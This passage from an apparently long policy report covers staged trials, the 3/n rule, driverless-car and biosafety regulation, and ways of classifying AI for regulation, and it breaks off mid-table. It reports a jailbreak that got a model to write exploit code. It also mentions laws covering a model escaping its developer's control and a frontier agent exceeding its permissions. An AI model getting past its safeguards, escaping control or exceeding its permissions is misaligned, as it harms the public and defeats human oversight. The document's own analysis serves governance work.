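| 4, after approval | Several thousand or more | Look for rare or slow side effects in ordinary use |

Only about one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 trials reach the market. Testing in phases lets companies discover most of the failures while few people are taking the drug.

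Even a small phase can be too large if everyone takes the drug at once. In March 2006, researchers at a London hospital gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men, about ten minutes apart. The dose was one five-hundredth of an amount that had seemed safe in monkeys. Within a day all six were in intensive care with failing organs, though all survived. If the researchers had treated one man and waited until the next day, they would have harmed one person instead of six. European regulators now expect a gap between doses for the first volunteers. The number of people a trial can harm depends on how many are exposed before anyone would notice a failure. That may be far fewer than the whole group, or everyone in it if the harm is slow to appear.

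Large drug trials also separate the people who run the trial from those who judge whether it should continue. An independent committee looks at the results as they come in and can recommend stopping, while the company usually doesn't see which treatment is doing better. This keeps the decision away from people who have spent years on the drug and want it to succeed.

### What a clean record proves

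The 3/n rule of thumb, already applied to reactor accidents, comes from a short calculation. If each of *n* independent trials has a probability *p* of failure, the chance that they all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, people can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. After 3,000, they can claim that it is below 0.1 per cent. A drug that kills one patient in 5,000 has a better than even chance of killing nobody in a trial of 3,000 people.

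The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower, even zero. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so a good record is still useful evidence after one accident.

Detecting harms that also have other causes requires much larger trials. If 1 per cent of patients would have a heart attack anyway and a drug raises this to 2 per cent, researchers need about 2,300 patients in each of two groups to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. This is one reason harms like those from Vioxx can go undetected before a drug goes on sale.

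The rule also suggests how fast to expand. After a stage of 300 users with no failures, a failure rate of 1 per cent is still possible, so a next stage of 3,000 users could cause about 30 failures, and one of 600 users about six. A stage *k* times as large as the last failure-free one could produce up to about 3*k* failures. A tenfold increase may be reasonable if failures are visible at once, because the organisers can stop after the first few. If failures take a year to appear, the organisers may learn about all 30 together.

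All this assumes that the trials are independent and that conditions stay the same. Cars running the same software share its faults, so a thousand days without incident in similar weather are not a thousand independent tests of how the software handles snow. Changing the software also makes the earlier record less relevant.

Experience may never provide enough evidence about rare disasters. In 1982 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. Morone and Woodhouse calculate that for a reactor with 200 people living within a mile, an accident that killed one of them should happen no more than once in 10,000 years. By the 3/n rule, proving from experience that reactors meet this limit would take 30,000 reactor-years without such an accident, or 300 years for an industry of 100 reactors.

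Engineers instead use *fault tree analysis*. They list the sequences of failures that could cause an accident, use long experience with similar parts to estimate how often each pump or pipe fails, and combine these figures to estimate how often an accident would happen. This is a good way to find weak parts, but the final estimate will be too low if the engineers miss a sequence, or if one fault can disable several safety systems they assumed were independent.

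### Driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock (2016) used similar statistics in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, to work out how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. Their figure for human drivers, which *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reproduces, was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to do this. Showing that the cars were 20 per cent safer than people would take about 5 billion miles, because a small difference takes much more driving to detect.

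Susan Paddock told the trade magazine Automotive Fleet that no developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety before the cars went on sale. They called for other testing methods and for regulations that could change as people learned more.

Ten years later, one company has almost reached the first of these distances by carrying passengers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It says they had 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 82 per cent fewer causing any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. For the serious crashes, that means about three instead of 58, a difference far too large to be due to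 chance.

These are Waymo's own calculations, but the crash data come from reports that federal rules require, the methods have passed peer review, and other researchers can download the data. The calculations compare Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk ones and those in old cars, so they don't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. They also leave out motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo's advantage varies by type of crash, with 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at junctions but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

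Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison with human drivers. If no one had died in 271.3 million miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human average. Counting one death, whoever was at fault, raises the limit to about 1.7, and Waymo cars have been in fatal crashes. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a row of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger because there are more of them. It is probably relevant to deaths too, since many fatal crashes begin the same way as crashes that only injure people.

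RAND was therefore right that nobody could prove self-driving cars safe in advance. Regulators could still reasonably allow them on the road, because a crash usually harms only a few people and the authorities can take a fleet out of service. Waymo decides whether new software is ready before releasing it, based on a *safety case* rather than its crash record. A safety case is a documented argument, with test results, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The crash record later shows whether such arguments can be trusted.

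### A stopping rule and a missing video

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was much less successful. In August 2023, California's utilities regulator let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, one of its cars collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet while officials investigated, and Cruise agreed.

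On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Under California's rules, the DMV could suspend permits immediately if a company's cars posed an unreasonable risk or if the company had misrepresented their safety, and it cited both grounds.

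The DMV said Cruise had shown its officials video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. Later, a law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to play all of it, but that a poor internet connection had probably prevented officials from seeing the end. The firm also found that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

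The stopping rule worked, but the missing information delayed it by three weeks, during which the other cars kept running software that could drag an injured person. Cruise soon recalled 950 cars to fix the software, but the damage to trust was harder to repair. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country within days of the suspension, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024. The suspension applied only to Cruise, so Waymo could continue, and one developer's evasiveness did not deprive the public of the technology.

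### Relaxing the rules on recombinant DNA

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacterium infected a laboratory worker, and Berg cancelled the experiment. In 1974 a committee of scientists asked researchers to observe a voluntary moratorium on the most worrying kinds of experiment, and they did. A conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 kept the moratorium on those experiments and drew up safety guidelines for the rest.

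The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned these guidelines into rules in June 1976. It banned six types of experiment, including any that deliberately released altered organisms into the environment. For other experiments, it required more protection as the potential danger rose. The riskiest had to be done in sealed laboratories with air locks. Researchers also had to use weakened bacteria, usually a laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12, so that anything that escaped would probably die.

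NIH then paid for research into whether the danger was real. Morone and Woodhouse describe several kinds of evidence.

- Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion K-12 bacteria. All the bacteria died within a few days.
- Researchers checked 64 laboratory workers over two years and never found K-12 in their stools. By the 3/n rule this is weak evidence on its own, since it could not rule out that nearly 5 per cent of such workers would carry the strain.
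- Laboratories had used K-12 for more than 30 years without a known problem. In a study of almost 4,000 infections that people caught in laboratories, only two involved any kind of *E. coli*, and neither spread to another person.
- In a deliberate worst-case experiment, scientists put the DNA of a virus into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. Only one of 13 combinations caused illness, and it did so much less often than the virus itself.

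Each result had exceptions. Some strains of *E. coli* can settle in the gut of a person taking antibiotics, and critics pointed out that the mice had fallen ill by a route that had not existed before. But to cause an epidemic, the bacteria would have to escape, survive, spread and be dangerous, and the evidence suggested that each of these was unlikely. NIH relaxed its rules in 1978, 1980, 1981 and 1982. By the spring of 1982 it no longer prohibited any category of experiment outright.

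Some critics thought the scientists had looked after their own interests. NIH was regulating research that it also funded, and scientists agreed noticeably more that the risk was low once Congress was considering 16 bills to control their work. Morone and Woodhouse were not persuaded, partly because the Atomic Energy Commission had the same two roles, yet experts still argued fiercely about nuclear power. They accepted that NIH could have tested more thoroughly and relaxed the rules more slowly. The evidence was also mostly about K-12, yet NIH eased the rules for other organisms too. No known epidemic has come from such research in the decades since, which supports NIH's judgement.

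### Gain-of-function research

American policy on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous, has changed direction much more abruptly. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka reported that they had altered bird flu viruses to spread through the air between ferrets. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It ended the pause in December 2017 and had the health department review such projects individually, though the department reviewed only a handful.

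A broader policy from 2024 was about to take effect when President Trump replaced it in May 2025 with an order suspending funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The order called for a new policy within 120 days, but officials took more than 14 months.

The funding ban that the United States Government (2026) issued in July applies to any biological agent rather than a fixed list of pathogens. It covers work that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as easier transmission or resistance to vaccines. Research that only might have such an outcome can go ahead once an independent panel has reviewed it. If an approved experiment unexpectedly appears to meet the definition, the lead scientist must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Scientists and institutions that fail to recognise and report such work can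 lose federal funding for up to five years. Agencies have 180 days to explain how they will apply the policy, and the 2025 suspension continues until they have done so and the review system is in place.

Microbiologists disagree about the resulting policy. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories are broad enough to weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. The society's strategy chief, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomed the policy, partly because it provides case-by-case oversight of borderline work that no list could anticipate.

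The method that worked for recombinant DNA is hard to repeat for gain-of-function research. In the 1970s scientists could weaken the host bacterium and still do most of their experiments. Gain-of-function researchers often want to study the added danger itself, so weakening the pathogen may defeat the purpose. Nobody could ethically feed the resulting pathogen to volunteers, and a clean safety record would take too long to build up, as it would for nuclear reactors.

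Regulators can still learn without running the dangerous experiments, by collecting reports of minor accidents and near misses in similar laboratories and by checking whether past gain-of-function work led to vaccines or useful warnings. So far, policy changes seem to have followed accidents, elections and the dispute over the origin of Covid-19 more than new data of this kind. A scientist planning a five-year project therefore can't tell what evidence would make the rules stricter or looser.

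### Building revision into the rules

Morone and Woodhouse thought that learning from experience was regulators' weakest strategy, because regulators mostly waited for errors and then reacted. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser explain that rules tend to stay as they are because agreement on them is hard to reach, which makes institutions reluctant to reopen them even when the evidence has changed.

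Restrictions can remain in force after the reasons for them no longer apply. In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration banned civilian aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because of the noise of sonic booms. The rule limited speed rather than noise, so it would have applied even to a quiet supersonic aircraft. The ban was still in force in June 2025, when the president ordered the agency to repeal it.

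Permissions can also outlast the reasons for them. In 1998, to help a young industry, Congress barred states from introducing taxes on internet access for three years. It extended the exemption repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016, when the industry was no longer young. Companies that benefit from a rule have a strong reason to defend it, whether they are internet companies with an exemption or established firms whose rivals can't afford to comply with a restriction.

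A *sunset clause* ends a rule on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. A scheduled review is weaker because the rule continues if officials miss the date or ignore the findings. Renewal can become routine, as it did with the internet tax exemption, so a sunset clause works better if someone has to publish the evidence before the vote.

Whether a restriction or a permission expires matters more than the expiry date. When a technology's mistakes are survivable, the restriction should expire, so that the restriction's supporters have to show that people still need it. When a mistake could be catastrophic, the permission should expire, so that the developer has to earn a renewal. A pause in training AI models also raises the question of who has to act to end it. The expiry date should leave time for harm to appear, since a two-year review cannot show whether a product causes cancer after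 ten years.

Regulators rely on incident reports for evidence between reviews. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser recall that when steam trains were new, the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected the much greater danger of exploding boilers. A reporting scheme limited to the harms people already expect would repeat this mistake. Reports should also cover minor events that would otherwise go unnoticed. American developers of driverless cars have to report even minor contact that causes damage, whereas the police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes involving human drivers. Regulators get more honest reports if they punish concealment much more severely than error, which is also the idea behind NASA's confidential scheme for pilots.

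A *named trigger* is a result that people agree in advance will lead to a particular action. The wording needs care. In 1958, the Delaney Clause prohibited any amount of a food additive that caused cancer in people or animals. As chemists learned to detect one part in a billion, they found traces of suspect chemicals in more and more foods. The rule had become stricter simply because the instruments had improved, and Morone and Woodhouse judged it unrealistic.

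A trigger also has to allow for chance. Suppose a regulator will tolerate one injury per 1,000 users and runs a trial with 3,000. A product exactly at that limit would cause three injuries on average, but could easily cause four or five by chance. A rule that stops the trial at the seventh injury would have about a 3 per cent chance of stopping this product. It would almost certainly stop a product five times as dangerous, but one twice as dangerous would have about a 60 per cent chance of finishing the trial. A stricter trigger would catch more dangerous products but also halt more acceptable ones. The regulator should decide how much of each error to accept before the trial, because afterwards everyone will know which choice favours them.

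### A checklist for a trial plan

1. Describe the worst plausible failure, and show what would limit the damage if the main forecast were wrong by several times. If nothing would limit it, don't run the trial.
2. Give each stage a question to answer, and describe the result that would count as a failure.
3. Work out how long the slowest important harm would take to appear, and how many people would be exposed by then. Set the size of the stage by that number.
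4. Use the 3/n rule to calculate what a clean result would prove. If it would still allow an unacceptable failure rate, plan other tests or make the next step smaller.
5. Decide which results will lead the organisers to stop, shrink, continue or expand the trial, and publish these triggers before it starts.
6. Give the power to stop to somebody who will not profit from continuing, and make sure they can use it the same day.
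7. List what the developer has to report and how quickly, including near misses and unexpected effects. Give the regulator direct access to the original data and video, and set a penalty for withholding them.
8. Plan the withdrawal. Decide who will recall the product, who will pay, and what its users will do without it.
9. Treat any major change to the product or its surroundings as a new stage, and decide how much of the old record still applies.
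10. Set a date on which either the permission or the restriction will expire, and name the evidence that would justify changing the rules in each direction.

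## Sorting AI systems into those to try freely and those to restrict

A trial plan has to be about a particular product, and AI covers many, including spam filters, software that ranks job applicants, and models that can find and exploit flaws in a bank's computer systems. When a spam filter makes a mistake, somebody misses an email. A rule strict enough for the hacking model would be far too strict for the spam filter, so lawmakers and developers first have to divide AI into classes. They have done this by use, by the computing power used in training, by developer and by capability. Capability is closest to what makes a system dangerous, but it is the hardest of the four to measure.

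### By use

The European Union's AI Act divides AI systems mainly by what people use them for. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk uses include sorting CVs, marking exams, scoring credit and assisting in surgery. Makers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. For chatbots and deepfakes, the Act sets a lighter duty to tell people what they are dealing with. Most other systems have no special duties.

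This division works well for familiar harms. An unfair rejection does an applicant the same damage whether the software is old or new, so the rule doesn't go out of date with each new model. But "high-risk" in the Act refers to much milder risks than the catastrophic ones in the split approach. A CV sorter cannot cause a catastrophe, and its maker can usually check compliance without an outside inspector. Much of the high-risk class therefore belongs under trial and error, with conditions attached.

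Sorting AI systems by use misses dangerous uses that nobody declares. A general model has no single purpose, and someone who downloads one to write malicious software won't register that use. A list of restricted uses also misses any that the people who wrote it did not foresee. Apps that make fake nude images of real people spread widely before the EU added them to its list of banned practices, with effect from 2 December 2026.

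Makers can also dispute which class their systems belong in. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a system on the high-risk list can avoid that classification if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless it profiles people. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a disclaimer in the terms of use is not enough to keep a system out of the high-risk class if its marketing promotes a high-risk use. As of late November, the Commission had not adopted the final version.

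The European Union's July 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. It also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude software meant only for convenience or efficiency.

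Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says they only give the EU more time. The delay would be useful if it were spent finishing the standards, but the new dates apply whether or not they are finished. Makers also have a reason to launch early, because a listed system on the market before December 2027 is generally exempt from the duties until someone significantly changes its design.

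Use-based rules have lost ground in the United States too. Colorado passed a broad law of this kind in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with one based mainly on notices. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC complained that the new law removed important safety and testing requirements.

### By computing power

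The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a *systemic risk* if its developer used more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer may argue that its model is harmless despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission may add models below the threshold that it considers dangerous. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

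A computing threshold is easy to apply because developers know roughly how much computing power they will need before training a model, and nobody has to run a dangerous experiment to find out. The threshold also covers general models before anyone knows how people will use them.

A computing threshold misses everything that happens apart from training. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but the company released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to selected partners. The threshold cannot distinguish between them. It also doesn't count tools, such as a web browser, that let a model do more than it could in a chat window. A small model trained only on biological data could be dangerous in one field and still fall far below the threshold.

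A fixed computing threshold can become too strict and too lenient at once. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by June 2025, so that threshold no longer picked out a handful of exceptional systems. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today could be matched with 10²⁵ in about 27 months. Old, unremarkable models would stay above the threshold while newer ones with the same abilities fell below it.

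Computing power is therefore a good basis for deciding who has to test a model, but it doesn't reliably show whether the model is safe.

### By developer

California, New York and Illinois have laws on *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These laws combine a computing threshold with the size of the company.

| Law | In force | Main duties | Distinctive feature |
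|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days | Protection for whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Registration with a new state office |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to California's | Independent audits of compliance |

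New York defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the count includes later fine-tuning by the developer. All frontier developers must report critical incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, must register and publish a safety framework. California uses the same two thresholds. The revenue threshold lightens the requirements for universities and small companies, which pose less danger on average and have less money for lawyers.

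New York's law targets disasters rather than everyday harms. Its definition of catastrophic risk, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must have contributed by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

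Rules about companies have an advantage over rules about products because they can cover harm a model does before it goes on sale. A developer's own staff may use a powerful model for months, with access to the company's computers and fewer safeguards than customers would get. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that large developers must send New York a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from such internal use, and California requires similar summaries.

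Revenue is a weak measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by a former chief scientist of OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. A company like this could train a very powerful model and still fall below a revenue threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggested basing the threshold on a developer's spending on AI research, which would cover it. As prices rise and the industry grows, a fixed monetary threshold meant for a few giants also gradually comes to cover ordinary companies.

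The penalties are small too. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the first fine would be at most 0.2 per cent of a year's sales. The EU can fine a company up to 7 per cent of a year's sales for a banned practice.

All three laws require disclosure, and Illinois also requires audits, but none requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a model. Disclosure gives regulators evidence they would otherwise lack, though only about dangers that developers have looked for. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, although AEI had criticised California's earlier bill, SB 1047.

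At the start of December 2026, the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also cover developers above 10²⁶ operations. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the original bill would have stopped states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but that one of its sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. This rule would regulate an activity, and it could apply before any product existed.

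A federal rule would also have to keep up with changes in AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a proposal to override state laws for three years, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### By capability

A capability threshold is a defined dangerous ability that triggers stricter safeguards once a model has it. The best-known thresholds are in policies that developers wrote for themselves.

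The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of ability: helping to make biological and chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and improving AI itself. A model reaches the High threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and the Critical threshold if it could open up unprecedented new ones. OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and also while it develops a Critical one. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while New York's definition of a catastrophe starts at about fifty people.

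Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. Under one of its thresholds, a model needs stricter safeguards against misuse and theft once it can significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

These thresholds can apply to small models as well as large ones, and they don't need updating whenever training becomes more efficient. But it is hard to find out whether a model has crossed one. Testers can't ask volunteers to build a real weapon, so they use questions and harmless substitute tasks, and a model may do better later with tools they did not try. In 2025 both companies applied stricter safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models had crossed a biological threshold. That was sensible, but it shows that the tests had already stopped giving a clear answer and become outdated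 sooner than the threshold definitions.

The other weakness is that companies can change the thresholds they set. Anthropic originally pledged to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for its models' abilities, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's framework already allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

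Both companies can reasonably point out that if only one company stops, it may protect nobody. Still, the new policy makes a pause least likely when the race is closest and developers are under the most pressure to cut corners. A voluntary threshold is useful for discovering dangers and planning safeguards, but it cannot replace the hard cap in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, which holds whatever the developer comes to believe.

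### The restriction on Fable

Anthropic launched two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that made Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit.

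Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks a larger number of harmless programming requests. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to partners approved by the government. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who accepted extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

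If Anthropic's tests were right, the restriction responded to a false alarm. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. It says that the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. A short suspension while officials checked the report could have been justified, since they did not know at first how serious the jailbreak was.

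An export control was a bad fit in any case, because an order about nationality would have left an American criminal free to use the model. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, report that the order also raised doubts about whether export controls can legally govern access to a model at all. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, so the company could not tell what evidence would end the suspension. Anthropic objected to the order but said that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, under a law with a clear and fair process.

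Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging jailbreaks. It would score how much a technique adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easy the technique is to find. Amazon's discovery would presumably have scored low on the first measure. A scale like this could supply the missing trigger, but the companies that will have to follow it should not have the final say on the threshold.

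The episode also showed that a company can withdraw a model that runs only on computers it controls. Fable 5 had users all over the world, and Anthropic could still shut it off at once. It could not have done that if people had already downloaded the model.

### Staggered release, private verifiers and open models

In an editorial about the affair, republished by Mint, The Economist argued that the government was right to act before a catastrophe but had made up the rules as it went along. It wanted to formalise the emerging practice of having experts evaluate powerful new models and giving trusted institutions access before everyone else. Elected leaders would decide how much risk to accept. An industry body would do the technical work under government supervision, as in finance and electric power.

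The Economist argues for staggering releases rather than blocking them, because societies adapt better to gradual improvement. If regulators held back several generations of models, the few people with access would gain great power, and everyone else would face a sudden jump in capability when the models came out. This is a good argument for releasing models in small stages, but a weaker one for releasing any particular model, because a gradual series can still include a model whose first serious misuse nobody could reverse.

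Dean Ball wrote *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* after Anthropic had withheld the first Mythos model from the public because of its hacking ability. Ball had helped to draft the Trump administration's AI plan and generally favours light regulation, but he thought Mythos showed that leaving everything to the market would probably fail. He also rejected a single licensing body like the Food and Drug Administration. He argued that the risks of general-purpose AI are too varied for one agency to understand, and that both the industry and its opponents would put pressure on an agency with so much power.

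He proposed national transparency rules for the gravest risks, more money for government testing, and a network of private organisations to inspect the largest developers and check their safety claims. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed a legal role for such organisations. The state would approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and certification would help a developer defend itself in some lawsuits. The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient certifier and still gain the legal protection.

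Ball's objection to licensing is strong against an agency that would judge everything a model might do, but much weaker against one that checked only a few abilities, such as helping with biological weapons. His own plan also doesn't explain who could stop a release if an inspector found that a safeguard did not work. The Economist's evaluation period would fill that gap. The two proposals fit together fairly well, with private experts doing most of the testing and a public body holding a narrow power to block a release.

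Both have to deal with *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the files needed to run and modify them. The Economist reckoned that the best Chinese models, most of them open-weight, were only months behind the American ones. It expected a chip shortage and American measures against copying to widen the gap by months, or a year at most. America could ban the Chinese models domestically, but their makers would still have an enormous market in China. Permanently blocking American models would therefore keep a dangerous ability out of circulation only briefly, and would give up the benefits for much longer.

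This objection counts more clearly against a permanent ban than against a short delay. Six months can be valuable if people use them well. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected companies so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. The length of a restriction should therefore depend on what defenders can finish before an open model catches up. Some defenses will take longer than that, because although a software company can issue a repair overnight, protecting people from a new pathogen may take years.

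### Four systems, sorted

Four AI systems get different results when judged on the six tests for learning from mistakes and on what would be lost through delay. These judgements are about typical examples, and the details of a real product could change them.

A CV screener is suitable for trial and error as long as somebody keeps and checks records of its decisions across many employers. One bad decision can deprive an applicant of an interview, which is serious but survivable, and the employer can turn the software off. The difficulty is noticing when the software treats people unfairly. Suppose it accepts 20 per cent of one group of equally qualified applicants and 15 per cent of another. Researchers would need about 900 applicants in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. A small employer may never see that many, but the software's maker can pool the results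 of all its customers.

Hiring software may still need to be restricted even if a person takes the final decision. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) explains that the EU's draft guidance looks at how much the software influences the outcome. A manager who sees only the software's top ten candidates cannot correct a mistake about the eleventh.

A *medical triage tool* decides which patients in an emergency department need a doctor first. An error can kill, usually one patient at a time, but the same fault could repeat in every hospital that uses the tool. A patient sent home by mistake may die elsewhere, so the hospital has to follow up on the people it sent away. By the 3/n rule, the tool would have to handle 300 serious cases without a miss to show that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of them. If 2 per cent of arrivals are serious cases, it would have to assess about 15,000 patients.

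The hospital can start safely by recording the tool's recommendations without showing them to nurses, then comparing them with the nurses' decisions before anyone relies on the software. Delay can also harm patients, because a good tool would catch those whom tired staff miss, so a ban would be hard to defend. In the EU, a tool that is a medical device and also has a listed high-risk use follows the assessment procedure for medical devices.

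An open-weight general model adds little danger if it is well behind those already available, and publishing it helps researchers and small companies. The case for restricting it grows as its abilities approach a dangerous threshold, because nobody can undo publication. Users can also remove the safeguards, so evaluators should test the model without them and with the best tools an attacker could add. A developer can offer the model on its own computers first and publish the files later, which gives people time to discover problems while the developer can still switch it off.

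Comparing a new model with existing ones gives fair evidence of its risk, but it can mislead. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, every developer can say that its own release makes no difference, even as the releases together lead to a dangerous ability. Regulators therefore also need a fixed limit on capability that doesn't move as existing models improve.

A frontier agent with internet access carries out tasks by itself, for example by writing and running programs or logging into websites. It can act faster than a person can supervise, and thousands of copies may share the same fault. Suppose it completes 300 test tasks without exceeding its permissions. By the 3/n rule, it could still exceed them in 1 per cent of tasks, or 100 times a day if customers give it 10,000 tasks a day. The developer could learn from those errors if they were small and visible, but the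 trial would be too large if one of them could be a successful attack on a hospital network or a power company.

This is the only one of the four systems that should need permission at every stage, including use inside the company, and each permission should have an expiry date. An agent that can only read a few approved websites is much closer to the triage tool, so what an agent can connect to matters as much as the model behind it.

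| System | Instrument | What would justify looser rules | What would justify stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV screener | Free use, with liability, record-keeping and published audits | Several years of audits that find no unfair gap | One product comes to screen most applicants in an occupation |
| Medical triage tool | Product approval and a staged trial, starting with silent recommendations | A nurse independently assesses every patient | Frequent software changes, or no follow-up of patients sent home |
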